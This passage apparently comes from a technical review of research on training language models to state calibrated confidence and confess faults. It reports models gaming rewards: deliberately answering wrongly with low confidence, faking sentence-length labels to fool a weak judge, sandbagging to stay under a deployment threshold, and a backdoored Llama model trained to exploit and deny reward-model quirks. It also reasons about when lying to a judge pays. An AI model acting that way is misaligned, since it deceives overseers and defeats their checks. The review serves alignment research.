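Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each answer depended on two paragraphs. They removed one of these from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used GRPO but left out the division by the group's standard deviation.

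They also built a fairer comparison than a model trained only for correctness. After training that model, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to read each question and solution and predict whether the answer was right, once with the log score as the loss and once with the Brier score. These classifiers can't affect the accuracy of the answers, but this approach requires training and running two large models.

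| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With log-score classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| With Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

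On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A classifier achieved most of the same improvement. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of correctness-only training, but still large. The better of the two classifiers came close, at 0.24, though RLCR was clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

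On mathematics, after training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). RLCR caught up when the model was first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks then dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because it had started putting arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

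RLCR's reward improved calibration more than the written uncertainty analysis did. On HotpotQA, a model trained only for correctness had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 even when told to analyze its uncertainty, while the RLCR model had 0.09 without the analysis. The benefit varied by model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

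Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the same reward. As an alternative to stated confidence, they used the critic, a second network that older training methods use to predict the reward. The critic learns by minimizing the squared error of its predictions, which is in effect the Brier score. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) was 0.06 for the critic and 0.18 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, stated confidence did better, with an error of 0.46 compared with 0.67 for the critic. The model's stated confidence had an error of 0.82 on SimpleQA before this training, so what it learned on mathematics did carry over, but it was still far too confident, since it answered only 6% of the questions correctly.

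A developer who can train a separate model on the questions users will ask has little need for stated confidence. The main advantages of stated confidence are that it doesn't require a second large model and tends to remain more reliable on unfamiliar questions.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Wu and colleagues first tried training a model directly on Kalai and colleagues' reward, with a random threshold in each prompt. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many different tasks at once.

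He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to GRPO. Suppose three of four sampled answers are right and one is wrong. Each right answer earns 1, and the wrong one earns −1 at a threshold of 50% or −9 at 90%. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same in both cases, +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, and groups with all three outcomes (right, wrong and abstention) were rare.

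He and colleagues therefore dropped the division. That made the large penalties at high thresholds dominate training, so they multiplied all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, with b rising from 0 to 1 during training. This factor doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The abstention rate fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0, and the model failed to distinguish the thresholds when b was fixed at 1.

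With both changes, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested.

To compare this with RLCR, He and colleagues discarded RLCR answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold t. They then scored both methods with the threshold reward, rescaled by 1 − t and averaged over the thresholds. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model but lower with the 30-billion-parameter model. The RLCR model also stated its confidence only in steps of 10%, whereas the prompted threshold could be varied in steps of 1%. Neither method worked well on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model's accuracy was on average about 37 percentage points below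 the threshold with either method.

### Several answers and single claims

Some questions call for more than one answer, such as a list of possible diagnoses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to such questions. The model gives three different answers, each with its own confidence, and its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss.

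On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, the first answer's confidence had an ECE of 0.01, about as good as single-answer RLCR's 0.02. The three answers included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 in three separate samples from the single-answer model, and used less than half as much text. However, the first answer was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

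On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, the first answer's ECE was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Puri and colleagues had expected training to correct this overconfidence because the reward penalizes it, but it didn't.

Long texts raise a different problem because some of their claims may be right and others wrong. Wu and colleagues had a model attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution. They could check only the final answer automatically, so they combined the confidences into a single number and applied the RLCR reward to that.

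Multiplying the steps' confidences treats the steps as independent, but errors tend to occur together. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution even if 80% is too high for each step. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to give at least one step 11% to get the same confidence for the whole solution. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, using the lowest confidence worked better, with a calibration error of 0.26, compared with 0.31 for the product and 0.46 before training. The AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 and 0.62.

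In the lowest-confidence method, only the least certain step affects the reward, so the model has no incentive to report accurate confidence in the other steps, as long as it rates them higher. Both methods also need a final answer that someone can check, which a biography or a summary doesn't have.

All these experiments trained open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also asked frontier models to state their confidence, but only for comparison. On BeyondAIME, accuracy rose with stated confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, but hardly varied with it for the other frontier models. GPT-5's calibration error was 0.16, close to the trained 4-billion-parameter model's 0.18, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.71 against 0.90. The comparison can't show whether OpenAI used a scoring rule in training.

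## Failures found in calibration rewards, 2025 and 2026

RLCR's reward is correctness minus the Brier loss. It favors honest attempts only because the bonus for a right answer is large enough. With a smaller bonus, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly and stating low confidence, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues had already shown that this is possible in theory. Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards allow it and observed it in training.

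### Rewards that make failure pay

Suppose a right answer with stated confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q). A model that is right with probability p, and says so, expects

$$W(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$$

A reward is non-hackable if it meets two conditions. Honest confidence must earn the most, as under any proper rule, and W(p) must rise with p, so that a better answer earns more. (In a weaker version, which covers the plain 0/1 reward, ties are allowed in both.)

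To see why the second condition matters, suppose W is higher at 20% than at 40%. A model with a 40% chance of being right can then answer properly half the time, write gibberish the other half, and state 20% every time. Its stated confidence is accurate, and it gets a higher average reward than it would by always answering properly.

Checking the condition takes only one comparison. By the same reasoning as for RLCR, the slope of W is f(p) − g(p). Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so this gap is smallest at 0% confidence. A proper reward is therefore safe if, at 0% confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. This extends RLCR's theorem to rewards whose bonus for a right answer varies with the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues also proved that every smooth non-hackable reward is a mixture of Kalai and colleagues' threshold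 tests, plus constants.

Now take correctness minus k times the Brier loss. A right answer earns 1 − k(1 − q)² and a wrong one −kq², so an honest model expects

$$W(p) = p - k\,p(1-p) = (1-k)\,p + k\,p^2$$

At 0% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns W(p) = 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.08 on average by trying, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. In general, the deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than an honest attempt when p is below (k − 1)/k, which is one third for k = 1.5 and 90% for k = 10.

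When the reward is correctness plus the log score, the break-even point is about 65%. If the model can state any confidence above zero, no weight on the log score is small enough to be safe. But Tan and colleagues let models choose from only 101 confidence values, the lowest of which was about 0.5%, and with that limit a weight of 0.19 is safe.

### Models that gave up

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. One of their datasets, HotpotQA-Modified, removes two randomly chosen source texts from each question, so some questions lose evidence the model needs. The other two datasets in the table contain mathematics problems. The figures are accuracy after training.

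| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath-103K, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 32% | 53% |
| Brier reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | 53% | 23% | 10% | 32% | 0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20% | 6% | 2% | 27% | 0% |
| Correctness − Brier loss (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% | 31% | 51% |
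| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 63% | 42% | 21% | 31% | 53% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61% | 40% | 19% | 32% | 33% |

With a pure Brier or log reward, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers. When the Brier loss was doubled on HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, which suggests that it gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. By the end of training under such rewards, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the original HotpotQA, where the model could answer about two thirds of the questions, doubling the Brier loss lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

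The mathematics results fit the theory less well. The doubled Brier loss hardly affected accuracy on the hard BigMath problems, although the model solved only a third of them. On DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy to zero even on easy problems, more than half of which the model could solve after ordinary training. The model may have been unable to predict early in training which of these problems it would solve. If its overall success rate was below 50%, refusing every problem would have earned a higher reward than attempting them all. Once every sampled answer is a refusal with 0% confidence, all the samples earn the same reward, so training no longer moves the model away from refusing. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

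Selective hacking is easy to miss because overall accuracy can still rise during training if the model improves on the questions it attempts. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy might conclude that the reward works. Comparing the model's accuracy on hard questions with that of a model trained only for correctness would reveal the problem.

Accuracy under the non-hackable rewards was mostly close to accuracy under correctness-only training. The clear exception is the Brier-log hybrid, which gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It meets both conditions, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K problems was 20 percentage points lower, possibly because it rewards progress on hard problems even less than RLCR does. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.016 to the expected reward, compared with 0.03 under RLCR.

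Non-hackable rewards also differ in which errors they penalize more. If the true probability is 70%, the Brier loss penalizes reports of 50% and 90% equally, by 0.04. The hybrid penalizes 90% by 0.13 and 50% by 0.05, so a model that can't estimate its chances precisely does better by erring on the low side. Tan and colleagues built rewards ranging from lenient to strict on overconfidence. The models' errors generally shifted in the expected direction, with correctness-only training producing the most overconfidence. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many answers had an invalid format.

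Some developers may want a model to abstain when it will probably be wrong. Tan and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t, then subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. They describe t as the point below which abstaining is better, but the actual point can be higher if an abstention counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. With their change, RLCR gives an expected reward of (p − t)² for an honest attempt with probability p of being right, and t² for an abstention counted this way. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward until p reaches 2t. With t = 25%, the model would do best to abstain on every question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

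### Updates that push toward certainty

A reward that favors honest confidence can still produce an overconfident model if the training method distorts that reward. GRPO can distort it by dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step that He and colleagues blamed for their model's failure to respond to thresholds. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied models that forecast random events, where all the forecasts in a group share one outcome.

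Suppose an event has a probability of 70%, and GRPO samples two forecasts, 65% and 75%. If the event happens, the 75% forecast has the better Brier reward, by 0.06. If it doesn't, the 65% forecast is better by 0.14. Since 0.7 × 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.14 are both 0.042, the two forecasts have the same expected reward, as they should when they are equally far from the true probability.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size, so the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the outcome. The 75% forecast is better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4, and training raises the model's forecast. The same happens with forecasts of 85% and 95%, since the higher one is still better 70% of the time. Training therefore keeps raising the forecast until the model claims near-certainty. For events with a probability below 50%, training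 lowers the forecast toward zero.

Subtracting the group mean does not cause this problem. Bereket and Leskovec show that without the division, the expected advantage is the correct value multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. This changes the size of the update but not its direction.

They first tested this with a minimal artificial model that chose one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 categories of events. They then trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether, in real experiments in cells, reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a set of others. Both tests used the log score as the reward.

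| | ECE, artificial data | Accuracy | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO, which trains a second network to predict rewards | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, a model trained with ordinary GRPO ended up forecasting the highest or lowest available probability in every category. The problem didn't show up in accuracy, which depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. Calculations with the Brier score showed the same bias, although Bereket and Leskovec didn't train a model with that score.

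Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. Let $p_k$ be the probability of outcome k, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the sampled forecasts' scores if that outcome occurs. In a large group, standardized GRPO updates the model as if the true probabilities were proportional to

$$\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is right only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. In the example with two outcomes, forecasts clustered around 70% differ more in score when the event doesn't happen, and the target becomes about 84%. When the forecasts reach 84%, the target has moved to about 93%. With three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. It makes forecasts more extreme if the likelier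 outcomes have the smaller standard deviations.

The proof assumes that all forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence. In the experiments, GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, searched for its own evidence about events such as policy decisions, so forecasts in the same group could rest on different articles. Training with the division still made both the Brier and log scores progressively worse than training without it, whichever of the two served as the reward. The share of events on which the model's top choice was right didn't change significantly. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme.

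Ye and colleagues also found that capping the log score's penalty makes the score no longer proper. Their version scores any probability below 0.1% as if it were 0.1%. Someone who thinks an outcome has a 0.05% chance therefore loses nothing by calling it impossible, and gains slightly by giving that probability to another outcome. The effect is tiny for ordinary forecasts, but the cap removes the penalty for false certainty about rare events.

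In self-assessment, unlike forecasting, each sampled answer can have its own outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), for example, uses groups of attempts at the same task and scores the confidence stated at each step according to whether that attempt succeeded. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the division rescales all their scores by the same factor, so it doesn't favor one outcome over the other within the group.

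But a model often gives the same answer in every sample, especially to a factual question, so the samples are all right or all wrong. If such answers are right on 70% of questions, the example with forecasts of 65% and 75% applies unchanged, and training should push the model toward claiming to be certain of them. Leaving out the division, as Damani and colleagues did, requires no extra computation.

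Models can also end up reporting only a few round numbers as their confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models often default to values such as 0.8 or 0.9, which makes it hard to pick out the most reliable answers. A proper scoring rule does little to prevent this, because rounding 84% to 80% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. The proposed remedy adds one reward for spreading confidence over the whole scale and another for using distinct values.

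Because these additions depend on the stated confidence, they can themselves reward false reports. Suppose a model gets a bonus of 0.01 for stating a value no other sample has used. It can then move its report by less than 10 percentage points and still gain overall, since this lowers its expected Brier reward by less than 0.01. The model would get the same bonus for random variation as for a real distinction between answers. Developers therefore have to keep such bonuses very small and check that the added variety helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

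### A grader that makes mistakes

All these rewards depend on a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model. A scoring rule rewards the model for predicting the grader's decision, even when that decision is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The probability that it accepts this answer is

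$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.65$$

A proper rule therefore gives the highest average reward for a stated confidence of 65%. A model that reports 60%, its true chance of being right, gets less reward, so training moves it away from the honest figure. With these error rates, the stated confidence that maximizes average reward is 0.2 + 0.75p for an answer with probability p of being right.

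| Chance of being right | Best-paid confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 91% |

The model learns to overstate its chances on hard questions and understate them on easy ones. The largest errors are on the answers that users most need to distrust. If the developer measures calibration with the same grader, the expected calibration error can be zero, which hides the problem.

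A developer who knows the error rates can undo the distortion by subtracting 0.2 from the stated confidence and dividing the result by 0.75. People could estimate the error rates by checking a random sample of the answers. For the gap between 60% and 65% to equal two standard errors, they would have to check about 380 answers at that level of confidence.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all answers. A model grader may accept a confident, detailed mistake more readily than an obvious one. Suppose a second answer has only a 50% chance of being right, but is so persuasive that the grader accepts it half the time when it is wrong. The grader then accepts it with probability 0.725. RLCR's expected reward is the square of this probability, or 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the answer that is more likely to be right. Training would favor the worse answer, and the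 model would state 72.5% confidence in it.

A grader that resembles the model is especially risky. If it shares all of the model's mistaken beliefs, it accepts every wrong answer, and the confidence that maximizes reward in the first example rises from 65% to 97%. A separate model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may have learned many of the same ones.

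These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, and real graders could be much better or worse. Tan and colleagues mention the problem as a limitation of their work, since noise in the grading may carry over into the model's confidence. Such training already uses models as graders. When Ye and colleagues reproduced OpenForecaster, an earlier method for training forecasters, they used a 4-billion-parameter model to judge the free-form answers. Models can compare an answer with a known outcome fairly easily, but judging whether a summary is fair without a reference is harder, so more mistakes are likely there.

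### Confidence that tracks consistency

Even a reward with the right weights, an unbiased update and a perfect grader can only teach a model to report the information it has. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what that information is. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, and tested them on topics absent from the training questions.

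The models stated their confidence before answering, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. This let Yax and colleagues calculate two quantities exactly for each question. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how strongly the model concentrates on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if it always picks the same option and ln M if it picks each equally often. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, one of which is right. Its accuracy is 1%, so a useful confidence estimate would be close to 1%, but its consistency is 0.88.

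The training used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. It minimized the squared gap between predicted and actual accuracy, which is the same goal as under the Brier score. A small added component read the prediction from the model's internal activations. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73.

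Whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It strongly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was well below that. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

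This is probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while questions on a new medical topic such as ophthalmology did not. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency more closely there too. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training questions.

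Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two different things. One is to detect from their own internal state how strongly they favor an answer, which works on any subject. The other is that they are often wrong about a particular topic, which they can learn only from their results on that topic, much as an outside observer would. A firmly held false belief may look the same inside the model as a true one.

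This would explain why calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the training questions for which it strongly favors one answer. If it can't tell which of those answers are right, a proper scoring rule rewards it most for stating 80% confidence in all of them. In a new subject where the answers it strongly favors are right only half the time, it will still state 80%. Training on questions from the new subject would help, but a different scoring rule wouldn't, since the model has no information that would lead it to state a different confidence.

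These experiments may understate how well a model can assess its own answers. The models were small, and they could not check an answer or work through the question before stating their confidence. Reasoning first might reveal a contradiction or a missing fact, even if the model would have given the same wrong answer every time without reasoning. On the other hand, the training target was the exact accuracy on each question, which is much more informative than the single right-or-wrong verdict a sampled answer receives in reinforcement learning.

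## Rewarding the self-report separately from the answer, 2025 and 2026

Confidence reward hacking is possible because one reward covers the whole output, so a good score for the stated confidence also reinforces a deliberately wrong answer. A developer can prevent this by calculating two advantages from two separate rewards and applying each to its own tokens:

$$\sum_{\text{answer tokens}} A^{\text{ans}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \;+\; \sum_{\text{confidence tokens}} A^{\text{conf}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

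Each gradient is the change in the weights that makes a token more probable.

With a single reward and a doubled Brier loss, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right. When the developer rewards the answer and the self-report separately, the answer tokens earn 0.4 on average for the attempt and 0 for the wrong answer, whatever the weight on the Brier loss. Separate rewards keep even the log score from favoring deliberately wrong answers.

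Although the rewards are separate, both sums use the same weights θ, so an update meant to change the model's confidence can still affect how it answers.

### Two rewards in one model

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, train both parts in this way and call the method Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). They argue that if an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, an update that makes right answers more common also raises its average confidence. Better calibration requires lowering that confidence, so the two updates partly work against each other.

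In DCPO, the answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for a stated confidence q is

$$-\,\bigl|\,q - [\lambda\,\bar r + (1-\lambda)\,c\,]\,\bigr|$$

where c is the answer's own result (1 or 0), $\bar r$ is the share of right answers in the group of eight samples, and λ sets the mixture. The group's share varies less than a single result, so it gives a steadier signal.

Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to accurate average confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and the absolute gap isn't one. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the model gets a question right 70% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right. The target is then about 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Reporting 70% confidence gives an average gap of 0.21, while reporting 85% gives 0.15, so the reward favors overconfidence. If the reward used the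 squared gap, the best report would be 70%.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later tested DCPO against RLCR, which uses a single reward. All three teams trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems, but their training settings and test sets differed. The table gives average accuracy and ECE when the model has to state its confidence.

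| Training | Ma and colleagues | Ni and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4%, ECE 0.372 | 60.2%, ECE 0.339 | 70.6%, ECE 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5%, ECE 0.139 | 53.9%, ECE 0.105 | 68.2%, ECE 0.159 |
| DCPO | 60.8%, ECE 0.128 | 58.8%, ECE 0.139 | 72.2%, ECE 0.217 |

DCPO was four to five percentage points more accurate than RLCR in every comparison, which is good evidence that separating the rewards protects accuracy. It was better calibrated than RLCR only in the original paper. In Fan and colleagues' test, DCPO was no better calibrated than the model trained only for correctness.

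Ni and colleagues conclude that DCPO still lowers accuracy by 5.0 points, because they compare it with their correctness-only model, which reaches 63.8% when it doesn't have to state its confidence. But that model reaches only 60.2% when it does have to, so much of the gap may come from asking for the confidence rather than from training it.

The stated confidences also clustered at a few values. On programming problems, Fan and colleagues found that the DCPO model gave its highest confidence value to half of its answers. The absolute gap may contribute to this clustering because it favors extreme reports, but the untrained model and the RLCR model also used only a few values.

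### Taking the confidence out of the text

Ni and colleagues also give the self-report its own weights. Their method, CoCal, uses squared error to train a small four-layer network to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The network learns from answers the model produces during ordinary reinforcement learning, including its early mistakes. CoCal can't affect accuracy because it never changes the model. On mathematics, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.096.

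The difference was larger when they tested the mathematics-trained models and networks on factual questions. DCPO answered about 32% correctly with an average confidence of 78%, and its ECE was 0.483. RLCR's ECE was 0.354, and one version of the small network had 0.104. The same kind of network trained only on answers from the finished model had 0.176, so training on the early mistakes seems to help. However, the model remains as overconfident as before in what it tells users, and people without access to its activations can't use the network.

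CREDO, a method from Fan and colleagues, computes confidence from the model's own token probabilities instead of sampling it as a number. It reserves two tokens and divides the probability of the first by their combined probability. The result can be anything between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly by reducing its squared difference from a target like DCPO's. In one training run, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.094.

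CREDO does let confidence influence the training of the answer, by giving more weight to surprises such as a confident wrong answer. Without this weighting, accuracy in that run was 72.1%. The weights are always positive, so they change the size of an update but never turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward.

### OpenAI's confessions

All these methods deal with whether an answer is right. A model can also ignore an instruction or exploit a flaw in a test while producing an answer that looks fine. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a separate report on such failures. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession with three parts:

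- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions and objectives that the answer should have met
- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- a list of uncertainties and difficult judgment calls

A second model, the judge, scores how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is, and whether the confession covers the uncertainties. This reward trains only the confession. The answer's reward depends on the usual qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness, and not on the confession.

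Separating the two rewards addresses two problems. If a confession could lower the answer's reward, the model would be penalized for admitting a fault. If the confession's reward also trained the answer, the model could gain by breaking an instruction on purpose and then reporting it, as in confidence reward hacking.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, its leading reasoning model at the time, using relatively little computation. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added the confession step 25% of the time. They then tested the model on tasks that were unlike those in training and were designed to provoke misbehavior, such as cheating on tests or making up facts.

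On average across these tests, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehavior that went unconfessed is higher, and depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved half the time, and 22% if it misbehaved a fifth of the time.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of those reports were already accurate. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often named the misbehavior as the reason it had failed an objective, and less often wrote that it was unsure.

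The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, more confessions counted as failures, mostly because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't mention that it was trying to stay under the threshold, which is what someone checking for hidden goals would want to know.

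### Why confessing might pay better than lying

The judge can make mistakes, so a model could in principle learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward for the self-report. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick, so the trick earns more on average. Reporting the trick afterwards is much easier than solving the task, because the model can point to the line of code that carries it out. The judge only has to check that line instead of searching the whole program for faults.

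Let d be the probability that the judge accepts a false denial, and h the probability that it accepts an honest confession. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, honesty has the higher expected reward when

$$h > d$$

A judge that accepts half of all false denials is therefore good enough if it accepts more than half of the honest confessions.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same weak model also judged the confessions, yet the share of failures that the model being trained confessed rose to nearly 100%.

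This is the most interesting result, because training with the same judge produced deception in one part of the output and honesty in the other. However, the task suits the argument unusually well, because the model can recount the words, and even a judge that counts poorly can check one sentence when a confession points to it. A run with the same task training but no reward for confessions would help show how much of the improvement came from that reward.

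### What a judged confession does not guarantee

Confessions have no theorem comparable to the one for proper scoring rules. The judge's opinion replaces an observed outcome, and honesty has the highest expected reward only where h exceeds d. A developer needs cases where the truth is known to measure either probability.

A confession also consists mostly of verdicts, not probabilities. Suppose the model thinks there is a 30% chance that it broke an instruction. If the judge rewards accurate verdicts, the model does best by reporting that it complied, just as it would if the chance were 1%. It can list its doubt among the uncertainties, but no formula ensures that the reward is highest when it describes the doubt accurately.

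OpenAI does not require correct labels for confession training, and Barak and colleagues regard this as an advantage because developers can add confessions to all their reinforcement learning tasks. But it also means that whether honesty earns more reward depends on the judge's ability. If a fault is so subtle that the judge would miss it 98% of the time, and so technical that the judge would accept an honest explanation of it only 90% of the time, then d is 0.98 and h is 0.90, and denying the fault earns more reward on average. The model could also confess to a trivial fault and leave out a serious one, and a judge that misses the serious fault would score the report as complete. A large penalty for omissions helps only if the judge sometimes detects them.

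Training a model to report honestly on faults that the judge can check may not make it honest about faults that the judge can't check. Reporting what the judge will accept earns the same reward as honest reporting when the judge is right, and more when the judge is wrong. Training therefore can't be relied on to favor honest reporting, although honesty may still be easier to learn, especially if the model can't predict which lies will succeed.

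Models may also not know what they did wrong. OpenAI found that almost all of GPT-5 Thinking's missed confessions came from real confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions, rather than an attempt to mislead. This is reassuring, but it limits what the tests can show. If the model hardly ever lies in its confessions, most of the improvement from training probably comes from more careful checking, which is useful. Testing honesty requires a model that would otherwise hide its misbehavior.

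Developers can also look for misbehavior in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues see this monitoring and confessions as complementary. Confessions worked even when the model answered without written reasoning, and they may remain usable if future models reason less legibly. But their fixed format may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor given confessions often did worse than one given the chain of thought.

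### A reviewer with its own weights

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, did use a model that hides its misbehavior. Other researchers had trained this version of Llama-3.3-70B to exploit invented quirks of a reward model, such as a preference for answers that give the population of every country they mention, and to deny doing so. Because the quirks are fictional, a reader could not recognize the answers as cheating from general knowledge.

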